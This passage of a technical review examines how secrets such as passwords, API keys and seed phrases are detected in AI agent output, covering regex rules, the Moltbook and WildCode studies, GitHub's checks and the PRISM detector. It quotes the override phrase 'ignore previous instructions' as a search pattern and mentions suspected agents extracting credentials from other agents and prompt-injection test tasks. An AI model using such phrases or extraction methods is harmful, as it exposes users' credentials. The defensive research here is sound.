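The rule has no minimum length or entropy threshold, because the text in front is already strong evidence that a password follows. It finds "winter2024" in both commands. It also reports several things that aren't passwords:

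| Text in the agent's output | Reported as a password | What it really is |
|---|---|---|
| `PGPASSWORD=$DB_PASS psql` | `$DB_PASS` | the name of a variable |
| `PGPASSWORD=$(gopass show db) psql` | `$(gopass` | the start of a command that fetches the password |
| `PGPASSWORD=<password> psql` | `<password>` | a placeholder |
| `PGPASSWORD=*** psql` | `***` | a password that another tool has redacted |
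| `grep 'PGPASSWORD=.*' deploy.sh` | `.*` | a search pattern |
| `PGPASSWORD=, sshpass -p or mysql -p` | `,` and `or` | part of a sentence about passwords |

The text in the last row comes from Apiiro's warning about these commands, as quoted by Cybernews. An agent that summarised the warning could set off two false alerts.

The rule could avoid all of these errors except "or" by discarding values that start with a dollar sign or an angle bracket, and values without any letters or digits. But in `PGPASSWORD='$ecret9'`, the single quotes make the shell treat the dollar sign as an ordinary character, so it is part of a real password. To keep such passwords, the rule would have to check for single quotes before discarding a value.

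Other cases depend on information outside the command. In `PGPASSWORD=postgres`, the password may protect only a temporary test database on the same computer, or it may be the unchanged default password of a production system. The host name can help tell which, if the agent printed it.

The rule also misses passwords in other notations, such as the JSON field `"PGPASSWORD": "winter2024"`, because it requires an equals sign after `PGPASSWORD`. If a quoted password contains a space, the rule matches only the part before the space, so a redactor would leave the rest in the text.

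Every additional command needs its own pattern. The MySQL client takes the password directly after `-p`, as in `-pwinter2024`. In `mysql -u root -p shop`, "shop" is the database name, and the client prompts for the password separately. If the MySQL pattern allowed a space after `-p`, as the `sshpass` pattern does, it would report database names as passwords. If it ignored case, it would report the port number in `-P3306`.

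Domus Docs' *CR-2026-02-26* (2026), the change log of a private computer system, describes a search of a Claude Code settings file with a simpler dictionary. Terms such as `PASSPHRASE=`, `_PASS=`, `_TOKEN=`, `API_KEY` and `gopass show` turned up a backup passphrase and several API credentials. None of the search terms matches `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` or the `PRIVATE-TOKEN:` header in the sample settings file from GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, although a format rule could detect the GitLab token by its prefix, "glpat-".

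GitLab recommends a rule that rejects any attempt to add a file with this name, which avoids the need to recognise passwords inside it. The rule doesn't check changes to copies already in the repository, so users have to remove those first. It also wouldn't block the transcripts that contributed to Apiiro's wider count.

### Database addresses and ordinary sentences

Apiiro's 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords and 43 logins for SSH, the protocol `sshpass` uses. Rules for database and SSH commands could therefore help with at most about 31% of the secrets. Some of the database passwords were probably in connection strings, which combine the login and the address, as in `postgres://app:winter2024@db.example.com`.

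Connection strings have a fixed structure, so a regular expression can find the password between the second colon and the @ sign. But Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that GitHub's default protection against pushing secrets doesn't block these strings. A search of a large collection of public code, described in the article, found 64,338 working connection strings for MongoDB, PostgreSQL and MySQL, about 12% of all the working credentials in the collection. Sample addresses in documentation have the same structure and can cause false alerts, as they did for GitHub Autopilot.

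Passwords in ordinary sentences are even harder to detect. An agent might write "I logged in as admin with winter2024" or "the password hasn't changed since March, it's still winter2024". A dictionary can contain "password" and "logged in", but the rule also needs a way to identify which of the following words is the password. Reporting them all produces many false alerts. Reporting only words with a digit misses passwords without one and still flags dates and version numbers.

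SpecterOps, a security company, released DeepPass2 in 2025 to find passwords of this kind. It uses regular expressions for keys with known formats and a fine-tuned language model to pick out passwords from the surrounding text. A larger language model then checks the candidates. This method doesn't require a pattern for every possible wording, but it takes more computing time than a word list. If the larger model runs on an outside service, the detector sends suspected passwords to that service.

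### Excluded words and the secrets they hide

Exclusion lists remove many false alerts. For instance, GitLab's sample token contains both "EXAMPLE" and "dummy", so a scanner can safely ignore it. But the lists also discard real secrets, as Rice's word filter did.

One reason is that a random key can contain a listed word by chance. Take a key of 40 random letters and digits and a list of 1,000 words, all of the same length k. If the scanner ignores case, each letter of a word has a 2 in 62 (1 in 31) chance of matching. A word can start at 41 − k positions, so the list discards about

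1 − exp(−1,000 · (41 − k) / 31ᵏ)

of the keys.

| Length of the listed words | Random keys discarded |
|---|---|
| 3 letters | about 72% |
| 4 letters | about 4% |
| 5 letters | about 0.13% |

Short words are therefore unsuitable for a list in which one match is enough to discard a key. This may be why Betterleaks discards a candidate because of a single word only if that word has at least five letters.

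A longer minimum doesn't help with passwords that people choose, since these often consist of words. Some also look like placeholders. Developers write "changeme" in a sample configuration to remind users to replace it, but if someone installs the program without doing so, "changeme" is the real password. A scanner that excludes it to avoid false alerts from documentation also misses it in the configuration of a running system. Trying the password would show whether it is real, but the scanner may have no connection to the database.

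Checking only the captured value for excluded words also prevents the scanner from ignoring a real token because of the text around it. For example, a command may send a token to `api.example.com` or write its output to `test.json`, and a scanner that checks the whole line for "example" or "test" would skip that token.

Some exclusions suit only certain types of text. The skills study discarded credential references in comments, documentation strings and code blocks within embedded documentation, because these usually explain how to use a program. But a developer who replaces a key may leave the old one in a comment, and it may still work. Code blocks in an agent's replies are also a likely place for a real credential, since agents use them for commands and configuration files.

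### Twelve words from a list of 2,048

A recovery phrase is easier to detect than a password made of words, because its words come from a public list and have to fit together. Many wallets follow a standard called BIP-39. To create a 12-word phrase, the wallet takes these steps:

1. It generates 128 random bits.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of those bits and adds the first four bits of the hash as a checksum, which makes 132 bits.
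3. It splits the 132 bits into 12 groups of 11. Each group is a number from 0 to 2,047 and stands for the word at that position in the list.

If all 128 random bits are zero, the first 11 words are all "abandon", which is word number 0. The last word is made up of the remaining seven zero bits and a four-bit checksum. The hash of 128 zero bits starts with 0011, so the last word is number 3, "about". A valid phrase that starts with 11 repetitions of "abandon" can end in any of 128 words, but "about" is the only one of them that starts with seven zero bits.

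A detector can reverse these steps. It looks up the 12 words, joins their numbers into 132 bits and checks whether the last four bits match the hash of the first 128. Twelve random words from the list pass this check once in 2⁴ = 16 times. A 24-word phrase has eight checksum bits, so random words pass once in 256 times.

Without the list, a detector could look for 12 lower-case words in a row. It could narrow the search slightly by requiring each word to have three to eight letters, as all words on the English list do. The next table estimates how often each test would match ordinary English text by chance, assuming that 70% of words have three to eight letters and 20% are on the list. Both shares are guesses, and the calculation ignores punctuation and treats neighbouring words as independent.

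| Test | Chance matches per million words |
|---|---|
| Any 12 lower-case words of three to eight letters | about 14,000 |
| 12 words from the list | about 0.004 |
| 12 words from the list with a correct checksum | about 0.0003 |

The list alone rules out nearly all chance matches here. The checksum is more useful in text with a higher share of listed words. If 40% of the words were on the list, matching against the list alone would produce about 17 chance matches per million words, and the checksum would reduce them to about one.

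An agent working on wallet software might print the full word list. The list contains 2,037 sequences of 12 consecutive words, and about 127 of them should pass the checksum by chance. A detector can avoid the resulting false alerts by ignoring very long runs of listed words.

The detector can't require a run of exactly 12 words, though, because "seed" and "phrase" are also on the list. If an agent writes "seed phrase" directly before the 12 words, the run has 14 words, and the detector has to test all three groups of 12 consecutive words. The real phrase always passes, and each of the other two has a 1 in 16 chance of passing.

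Sample phrases also raise false alerts. The phrase that contains "abandon" 11 times is one of the standard's published test cases. Hardhat, a tool for developing programs on the Ethereum blockchain, uses "test" 11 times followed by "junk" as its default phrase. Both pass the checksum test, so the detector needs an exclusion list with these exact phrases.

Formatting can hide a real phrase from a detector that only matches words separated by single spaces. Wallets often show the words in a numbered list, and an agent may store them as a JSON array. Removing numbers, quotation marks, commas and line breaks first solves this, but it also makes the printed word list look like one long run of words.

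Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet, checks its own phrases differently, so a detector that requires the BIP-39 checksum would reject at least 15 out of 16 of them. BIP-39 also has word lists in other languages, and a detector with only the English list would miss phrases written with the others.

A detector that requires all 12 words also misses a phrase if the agent cut off the last word. The first 11 words contain 121 of the phrase's 128 random bits, and the checksum is computed from those 128 bits, so only 2⁷ = 128 words can complete the phrase. Someone who finds the 11 words can try all 128 within seconds.

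## Agent posts and chat logs scanned for keys nobody had listed

Most of the tests so far used source code or settings files. Researchers have also searched text written by agents and chatbots, without knowing beforehand which secrets it contained. These searches first produce a list of possible secrets, and the reliability of the results depends on how the researchers check that list.

### 572 matches on Moltbook

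Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site where only AI agents can post. Many agents there use OpenClaw, a program that runs on its owner's computer and carries out tasks there, so an agent may have real credentials in its context when it writes a public post.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents wrote over nine days. They looked for eight kinds of sensitive content, but they name only a few of the patterns.

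| Category | Patterns named in the paper | Matches | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| API keys | the Anthropic prefix "sk-ant-api03-" | 572 | 101 |
| Hidden instructions | none | 87 | 58 |
| System prompts | "system prompt", "SOUL.md" (an agent's configuration file) | 6,128 | 2,119 |
| Agent manipulation | "ignore previous instructions", "override" | 5,105 | 1,605 |
| Environment variables | none | 5,818 | 728 |
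| IP addresses | none | 3,521 | 193 |
| Internal URLs | none | 3,109 | 282 |
| File paths | none | 1,036 | 397 |

API keys make up only 2% of the 25,376 matches. Some of the environment variables may also contain secrets, but a post that includes only a variable's name doesn't expose its value.

One agent, EmpusaAI, produced 8,118 matches, almost a third of the total. They were environment variables, IP addresses and internal URLs, not API keys. A family of at least seven agents called FloClaw added another 1,443 environment variables. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some operators were running automated tools to extract credentials from other agents. The counts are weak evidence for this because the search recorded what each agent posted, not what it collected. An agent that repeatedly posted the same technical template would also produce high counts, and 51% of all comments in the data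 were exact duplicates.

The 572 API-key matches average almost six per agent. The paper doesn't give the number of distinct strings, so the matches could include many copies of a few keys.

Zhang and colleagues don't report checking any of the 572 matches. They mention a string in Anthropic's format but print only its prefix, so it isn't clear whether the string included the other 95 characters of a complete key. If their pattern required only the prefix, it would also have matched a post warning other agents never to share anything that starts with "sk-ant-api03-".

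An unchecked count like this is useful for finding posts to inspect. The patterns found at most 572 real keys, and possibly none. The count is a poor guide to the total number of secrets on Moltbook, because the patterns may have missed other keys and passwords. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* similarly notes that GitGuardian's yearly totals don't establish that a credential worked or that anyone exploited it.

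### A larger search that tested the keys

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, searched 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook. Their data cover 40 days, including the nine days in the smaller study. They searched the text with regular expressions, then checked the matches with scripts, in some cases by trying a key on the service that issued it.

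| Pattern | Distinct values | Matches | Confirmed as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | 4 | 4 | none |
| Stripe key | 4 | 4 | none |
| AWS secret key | 3 | 4 | none |
| Private key | 2 | 5 | none |
| Google Cloud key | 1 | 1 | none |
| Password without a known format | 55 | 67 | could not be tested |
| API key without a known format | 12 | 13 | could not be tested |
| JSON Web Token | 12 | 16 | could not be tested |

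None of the 14 distinct values in the first five rows was valid when the researchers tested them. Some keys were several days old by then, so their owners may have already revoked them. The other 79 values, 85% of the total, lacked the context needed for a test. Zerhoudi and colleagues still list credential leaks among their findings, although they confirmed none.

Fourteen values is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from similar matches, finding none valid would be compatible with up to about 19% of such matches being valid (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

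The larger search covered a collection about 17 times the size of the one with 572 matches, but found only 26 API keys, counting the GitHub, Stripe, AWS and Google Cloud rows and the keys without a known format. The choice of patterns probably explains most of the difference. Zerhoudi and colleagues list no separate pattern for OpenAI or Anthropic keys, which agents are especially likely to have, and Zhang and colleagues may have used looser patterns. Without seeing the patterns and checking the matches, readers can't rely on even the order of magnitude.

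### Real keys in conversations with ChatGPT

In *WildCode Revisited*, an extended version of a 2025 conference paper, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues read many of their candidates. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the conversations in which ChatGPT had written code and called this subset WildCode. The models were chatbots, not agents, but a coding agent's replies mix explanation and code in a similar way.

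The search had three steps:

1. A set of regular expressions looked for text that resembled an API key, including strings that began with "CLIENT_SECRET" or "SECRET".
2. A classifier discarded strings that looked like placeholders, which ChatGPT often writes for the user to fill in.
3. The researchers read what was left.

| Step | Conversations left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with code | 82,843 | |
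| Match for a regular expression | 1,380 | 1.7% |
| Not discarded by the classifier | 209 | 15% |
| Real secret, according to the researchers | 111 | 53% |

In 84 of the 111 conversations, the user had supplied the secret. Those 84 conversations contained only 34 distinct keys, because some users pasted the same key and prompt into several conversations. The researchers compared ChatGPT's output with the user's text and counted a secret as user-supplied if a similarity score exceeded 0.5. They don't explain where the secrets in the other 27 conversations came from. ChatGPT may have invented some of them, and a reader can't always tell an invented random string from a real key.

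The researchers withheld the keys because some were still in use, though they don't say how they found this out. They describe WildChat as anonymised, so the process that removed personal details left working credentials in a public data set.

Real secrets appeared in about 1.3 of every 1,000 conversations with code. The true rate could be higher, because the paper reports no check of the 81,463 conversations that matched no regular expression or of the 1,171 that the classifier discarded. If 1% of the discarded conversations contained a real secret, the classifier missed about 12 and its recall was about 90%.

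### Why digits and entropy mattered most

The researchers generated 100,000 strings to train the classifier. Half imitated real secrets, such as AWS keys, GitHub tokens and random base64 strings. The other half were placeholders such as "API_KEY" and "insert_your_key", repeated characters and template expressions. Each string had a 10% chance of a random change to its characters, to keep the classifier from relying too much on any single feature.

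The classifier used LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. It used 43 measurements of each string and relied most on digit frequency and entropy.

Both follow from how the researchers made the strings. On average, digits make up about 16% of a random 40-character key of letters and digits, and about 62% of a random hexadecimal key. "API_KEY" and "insert_your_key" contain no digits. Their entropy is 2.81 and 3.37 bits per character, below the 40-character key's average of 4.76, partly because they are shorter.

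These measurements work less well on other strings. A tutorial might use "sk-1234567890abcdef" as a sample key. More than half of its characters are digits, and no character repeats, so its entropy is log₂ 19 = 4.25 bits. A real password made of ordinary words has few or no digits and looks more like the placeholders. The classifier's other measurements may correct some of these errors.

The strings that the researchers labelled as real secrets included UUIDs and hexadecimal digests (the format of file hashes), so the classifier learned to keep both, although they are usually harmless in agent output. In WildCode, the first step limited this problem by requiring something that resembled an API key.

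The classifier correctly labeled 99.7% of 15,000 generated strings not seen in training. It mistook 18 of the 7,500 placeholders (0.24%) for real keys. Of the 209 real conversations it kept, 98 contained no secret. If none of the 1,171 discarded conversations contained a secret either, the false-positive rate on real conversations was 98 / 1,269, or 7.7%, about 32 times the rate on generated placeholders.

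The rarity of real secrets explains little of this, since a false-positive rate of 0.24% would have left only about three harmless conversations among the 209. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because a conversation can contain several strings that might each cause a false alert. But the main problem is probably that real placeholders are more varied than the generated ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that the high score may not carry over to real text.

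### Testing whether a key works

The most direct way to check a candidate secret is to try it. GitHub's scanner does this for many services, according to the company's *Validity checks*. It sends the secret to the issuer, usually in a GET request, which asks for information without changing anything. It uses the least intrusive request available and avoids those that return personal information. It repeats the check periodically and labels the secret active, inactive or unknown.

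An "active" result is strong evidence that a string is a real key. An "inactive" result can mean that the owner revoked a real key an hour earlier or that the string was never a key. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* describes a secret with an "unknown" result as "possibly active". A scanner that reports only active secrets would discard revoked and possibly active keys along with the harmless strings.

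Sometimes only a small share of detected secrets work. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Only 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. At that rate, the 572 matches on Moltbook would include about 50 working keys, but the larger Moltbook search found none, so there is no good basis for choosing a rate.

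Live validation also creates a privacy risk, because the scanner has to send the secret to another company. If that company issued the key, it learns little except that someone is testing it. If the scanner misidentifies the issuer, it sends a possibly working key to a company that should never have received it. A detector that watches an agent's output would also need permission to make these requests, and its tests would appear in the issuer's records as use of the key.

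Unlike keys, passwords usually have no issuer that can confirm whether they are valid. If an agent writes "the admin password is winter2024", the message doesn't identify the server the password belongs to. Even when the agent prints the server's address, the server may accept connections only from inside a company's network. The 55 distinct passwords on Moltbook remained unresolved because this kind of context was missing.

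### Checking the surrounding text with a language model

A detector can also judge a candidate from the text around it, which works for passwords and doesn't require access to the server. GitHub's system first picks out lines that show how a program uses a value, such as storing it in a variable and later passing it to a database client or putting it in a request header. A language model then decides whether the value is likely to be a real secret. GitHub found that it could resolve most false alerts from a single file, and that adding whole files or repositories brought in too much irrelevant text.

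GitHub measured its 75.76% drop in false positives on alerts that customers had confirmed as false. Its target was 65%. GitHub says in one place that it tested "hundreds" of alerts and in another that it tested 1,500. The 1,500 figure is probably rounded, because no whole number of alerts out of exactly 1,500 gives 75.76%.

This test can't measure recall, because it contained no alerts known to be real. A model that rejected every candidate would have removed 100% of the false alerts. GitHub reports that the system maintained "strong detection performance", but gives no figure.

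An improvement in precision wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose a scanner raises 1,000 alerts, of which 600 are real, and the model removes 75.76% of the 400 false ones:

| Real secrets that the model discards | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 600 | 97 | 86% |
| 10% | 540 | 97 | 85% |

Users would see far fewer false alerts in both cases, but in the second, 60 real secrets would have disappeared without anyone noticing.

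GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a later evaluation that did measure recall. GitHub accepted a change only if recall stayed within a fixed limit, and it eventually removed 95% of the false positives in its test data. GitHub doesn't disclose the limit or the recall. It also warns against treating every dismissed alert as a false positive, because developers dismiss alerts after replacing a real key or to get on with their work. If a test set counted such alerts as false positives, the model would score higher for discarding real secrets.

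In the same evaluation, the model sometimes judged the wrong value when several appeared close together. For instance, it might be asked about a variable called `candidate_value` but base its answer on a nearby `example_token`. This error could be common in agent transcripts, where a single tool result might list twenty settings.

In October 2026, GitHub replaced its language-model pipeline with a cheaper one. Regular expressions find possible secrets, and a version of ModernBERT, a small language model trained to classify text, scores each one using its file path, variable names and surrounding text. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026), the new pipeline had 13% higher precision and 19% higher recall than the old one on the same public code. The developers kept near-duplicates of training examples out of the test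 data, which makes these figures more credible than a score on generated strings.

Recall can't exceed 100%, so a 19% gain means the old pipeline's recall was at most 84% (1 / 1.19), or at most 81% if the gain was in percentage points. Either way, the old pipeline missed at least 16% of the real secrets in the evaluation. It isn't clear how many of those misses came from the context check and how many from the step that found the candidates.

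The new model is fast enough to check code before GitHub accepts it. Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) reports that the model evaluates a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds. A detector that blocks an agent's output could tolerate that delay, but GitHub trained the model on files in repositories, and its accuracy on chat messages or command output is unknown.

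*Introducing Agentic Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for less structured text, with separate steps for finding and verifying credentials in emails, chats, documents and screenshots. GitHub adapted the system's verification method for the June test. Microsoft reports 100% precision on generated examples, with recall of 100% for a single type of credential and 98.33% for a mixture. WildCode's classifier also did almost perfectly on generated examples, but nearly half of the real conversations it kept contained no secret.

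## Searching for secrets already known: transcripts, bait credentials and a seeded pipeline

Someone who has a secret can search for its exact value. Owners can search a log for their own credentials before publishing it, and testers can search for fake credentials they have planted.

### An exact search of agent transcripts

Simon Willison (2026), in *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, announced a Python tool for checking files before publication. Willison, a programmer, publishes transcripts of his Claude Code sessions and often worried that one of them might reveal an API key. According to PyPI's *scan-for-secrets*, the project's description in the main index of Python packages, the tool works in this order:

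1. It collects the values to search for. The user can type them as arguments, pipe in a list, or keep a file of commands that fetch them, for example from a password manager.
2. It works out how each value would look in several common formats, such as JSON, and drops any form identical to the original.
3. It searches every text file in a folder and its subfolders for each form. It skips binary files and a few folders, including `.git`, where Git keeps a project's history.
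4. For each match, it prints the file, the line number, the format and the first four characters of the secret. If it finds nothing, it prints nothing.

The tool also returns a different exit code when it finds a secret, so a script can stop before uploading the files. A day after the first release, *scan-for-secrets 0.3* (Willison, 2026) added redaction. The tool lists the matches, asks for confirmation and replaces all of them, including escaped ones, with "REDACTED".

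### A password with a quotation mark

The second step matters for a password such as `kite"7042`. JSON puts a backslash before the quotation mark, and other formats have their own codes for it:

| Where the password is | How it appears |
|---|---|
| Plain text | `kite"7042` |
| JSON | `kite\"7042` |
| Web address | `kite%227042` |
| HTML | `kite&quot;7042` |

A search for the original nine characters finds only the first. In the JSON file, the search fails after "kite" because the next character is a backslash instead of a quotation mark. A key made only of letters and digits looks the same in all four places, so this problem mostly affects passwords and keys that contain symbols.

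The documented forms don't cover every case. Agent software may store a tool's arguments as JSON text inside a larger JSON record, which escapes the password twice and produces `kite\\\"7042`, a string that none of the forms matches. According to the description, the web-address form also replaces every character except letters and digits. If so, the tool would search for the password `kite-7"42` as `kite%2D7%2242` and miss it in most web addresses, because most software leaves hyphens alone and would write `kite-7%2242`. Decoding the text before searching it would solve both problems.

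### Common values and incomplete lists

A given key of 40 letters and digits would match random text of the same kind by chance about once in 5 × 10⁷¹ positions (62⁴⁰). Even a random eight-character password of lower-case letters and digits would match only about once in 2.8 trillion positions.

This changes if the value is short or also an ordinary word. The tool ignores empty values but has no documented minimum length. If a developer's database password is "postgres", the tool will flag every mention of the program of that name, and redaction would turn the address `postgres://db.example.com` into `REDACTED://db.example.com`. The user can notice this at the confirmation step, but if a detector redacted an agent's text automatically, the agent's next database command could fail.

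The tool can't find a secret that isn't on the list. Willison's example configuration file has commands that fetch keys for four AI services and an AWS secret. With that configuration, the tool would miss a GitHub token in the same transcript, although a simple regular expression would find it. It would also miss a token that the agent obtained by logging in to a service during the session. It would miss replaced keys too, because the commands fetch only the current ones. If a transcript contains an old key that its owner never revoked, someone could still use it.

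A mistake in the list of known secrets can look like a clean result. Suppose a user passes two environment variables to the tool and one of them is empty. The tool then searches only for the other value, finds nothing and prints nothing, as if it had checked both.

The AWS command in Willison's file works for one AWS account, but if the credentials file holds two, the command puts both secrets on one line. The tool treats each command's output as a single secret, so it would search for the two joined by a space and miss both. Users can avoid mistakes like this by checking that every command returns exactly one value.

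The list is also a risk because it gathers all the credentials in one place. Willison's file contains commands instead of the secrets, which avoids a second copy on disk, but anyone who can run those commands, possibly including the agent, gets every key. Passing secrets as arguments also exposes them in the computer's list of running processes, because the shell replaces the variable name with the value before it starts the tool. The Azure OpenAI key that Xia and Park describe got into a transcript through a process list.

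### Two million prompts with bait credentials

A planted secret avoids most of this risk because it opens nothing of value. The skills study used fake credentials in its sandbox for this reason, and developers can plant canaries in automated tests. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, used canaries in about two million prompts to find out what happens to prompts after they leave a customer's computer (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

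The experiment ran from July to November 2026. The bait included AWS keys for an empty account, SSH passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Moore controlled the accounts and servers that the bait pointed to, and watched for attempts to use them. This method needs no access to the AI companies' systems.

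The most serious results came from companies that host AI models. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three such companies was exposed. In the largest case, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of AWS requests.

The attackers next checked the account's file storage and two AWS services that hold secrets, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. They also tried to switch on AI models in the account and added users of their own to keep their access.

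Other bait revealed that some companies kept prompts or passed them on without any break-in. According to Cybernews, resellers on a marketplace for AI models could read and store customers' prompts with ordinary logging features. Some US providers forwarded prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it.

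Privacy settings did not prevent this. According to UA.News, from July to October, systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention". Those requests may have differed from the rest in other ways, but there is no evidence in these figures that the settings helped.

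### Tracing a credential to one request

Each secret went into a single request to a single provider, so when someone used a key, Moore could look up the provider, model, time and privacy settings. If the same key had gone to ten providers, its use would not have shown which one it came from. Unique secrets also rule out coincidental matches. Attackers constantly try common passwords such as "admin123" on SSH servers, but a login attempt with a random password found in only one prompt must come from that prompt.

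Even a request to a single provider may pass through several companies, including a router (a service that forwards prompts to different hosts), a reseller and a host. Moore therefore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to a hit. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore concludes that the attackers copied them where they entered the provider's infrastructure.

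A hit can occur without a person reading the prompt. Security software that checks links could open a planted address, and so could a model with web access while it answers. These explanations are less likely for hits that come weeks later, and they don't explain why someone added users to an AWS account.

The absence of a hit is much weaker evidence, because a company could store a prompt for years without anyone trying the key in it. Dividing the couple of hundred stolen keys by the two million prompts would not give a leak rate, since many prompts contained other bait or went to providers that had no breach. Techno-Science also points out that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

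The router OpenRouter has since removed three providers and is adopting canary tests itself, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. It also withdrew 125 connections to AI models from its Zero Data Retention option until they pass a check, some of them as a precaution. The magazine recommends removing known key formats from prompts before sending them, but this would miss most passwords, which one of the attackers had also collected.

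### Hiding the list from the detector

Testers can also use planted secrets to measure how well a detector finds unknown ones, by scoring it against a list of the planted values that it hasn't been given. Unlike with SecretBench, they know the total number of secrets, at least of the planted ones, so they can calculate what share the detector found.

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses this design to test a detector, also called PRISM, that works while a model is still writing. The test pipeline has four agents, each running on a different small open model. They plan the task, look up information, write code and carry it out. Each agent's output goes into a shared text that the later agents read. The agents work with a payment company's simulated files, which contain 40 different secrets.

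The 2,000 tasks cover 13 categories, such as prompt injection, impersonating someone in authority and reviewing a configuration. Without any defence, at least one secret leaked in 1,424 tasks (71.2%).

The scorer searched the output for the exact text of the 40 secrets. PRISM learned from 195 tasks in a separate set of simulated healthcare files. A program confirmed that the two sets shared no secrets, so PRISM could not have memorised the values it had to find.

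The separation was not complete, though. PRISM examines ten tokens at a time, a number Tapwal and colleagues chose to suit the typical length of the secrets in the test files. PRISM also has a fallback that stores a hash of every eight-character piece of each secret and compares these with the output. The fallback found nothing that the rest of PRISM had missed, so the results don't depend on it.

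Storing hashes instead of the pieces themselves does little to reduce the risk of keeping a list, because the pieces are so short. A modern graphics card can try all of the roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of eight letters and digits within hours. The next piece overlaps the first by seven characters, so it takes at most 62 more guesses. Adding a secret key to the hashes would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

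### Low entropy as a warning sign

PRISM computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from 16 signals as the model writes. It lets the text through if the score is below 0.30, masks the current token if the score is from 0.30 up to 0.60, and stops the output if the score is 0.60 or higher.

One of the signals is *next-token entropy*, which is different from the character entropy that Gitleaks and detect-secrets use. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Next-token entropy measures how evenly these probabilities are spread:

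H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where P(v) is the probability of token v. PRISM divides the result by its maximum, so that it lies between 0 and 1. If 64 tokens are equally likely, the entropy before this division is 6 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, it is only 0.08 bits.

When a model copies a random key from a file it has just read, it gives each next token a probability close to 1, so the next-token entropy is low even though the key's character entropy is high. The next-token entropy should be higher when a model invents a random-looking key, because it has no original to copy. This difference could help distinguish invented keys from real ones.

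But a low value shows only that the model assigns high probability to what comes next, which also happens when it copies a commit hash, a file path or a line of standard code. In the training tasks, outputs with a leak averaged 0.094 and clean ones 0.183, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both groups. The two groups overlap so much that this signal alone would separate them poorly.

PRISM therefore combines it with signals from the text itself. Of these, a regular expression for structured identifiers such as email addresses and UUIDs has the largest weight, followed by the concentration of probability on a few tokens and low next-token entropy. If no signal exceeds 1, as the paper defines them, text without an identifier match can score at most about 0.55 under the published weights, so PRISM could mask it but not stop the output. The researchers rescaled the signals for training, which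 might change that limit.

Many commercial models don't provide their token probabilities, so PRISM has to use only the text signals for them. In a test on 200 tasks, this text-only version had a leak rate of 1.4%.

### Recall of 71% without a leak

Tapwal and colleagues compared PRISM with eight other defences. The table shows two pattern-matching scanners and the best of the other defences, Span Tagger, a trained model that labels each token. The last column is calculated from the leak rates.

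| Detector | Tasks that still leaked | Reported recall | Share of the 1,424 leaks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 0.070 | 10% |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 0.279 | 39% |
| Span Tagger | 15.0% | 0.562 | 79% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.712 | 100% |

The paper reports a precision of 1.000 for every defence. PRISM's reported recall is only 0.712 even though it let nothing leak, probably because the paper calculates recall as a share of all 2,000 tasks, as El Yagoubi and colleagues do for missed violations. Only 1,424 of them (71.2%) leaked without a defence, so no detector could have scored higher on this measure. For PRISM and seven of the other eight defences, the reported recall equals 71.2% minus the leak rate. As a share of the tasks that would have leaked, PRISM's recall is 100%.

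Tapwal and colleagues give two other explanations. In one appendix, 0.712 is the share of leaking tasks in which PRISM acted before the fallback. That would leave about 410 leaks for the fallback to stop, but another appendix reports that the fallback contributed nothing. The second explanation is that recall counts suspicious passages, and PRISM can miss some of these while still preventing a complete secret from appearing. This is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if recall then exactly matched the leak rate without a defence.

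The scanners' results also depend on whether one counts copies of secrets or tasks that leak. Without a defence, each task leaked an average of 11.52 copies. With detect-secrets, the average fell to 0.45, a 96% reduction, but only 39% of the task-level leaks were prevented. The tasks that still leaked had about one copy each, perhaps because the scanner's rules didn't match the format of a few of the 40 secrets. One such secret in a frequently read file could account for hundreds of leaking tasks.

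The 0.0% also covers only complete secrets in their original form, because the scorer searched for nothing else. Exact and pattern matching can both miss a secret that an agent transforms or splits across messages. PRISM may also stop too late to hide the beginning of a secret. In the paper's sample trace, the model copies a credential from about token 16 to token 30, but the entropy falls below the warning level only at about token 20.

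### Problems with the published scores

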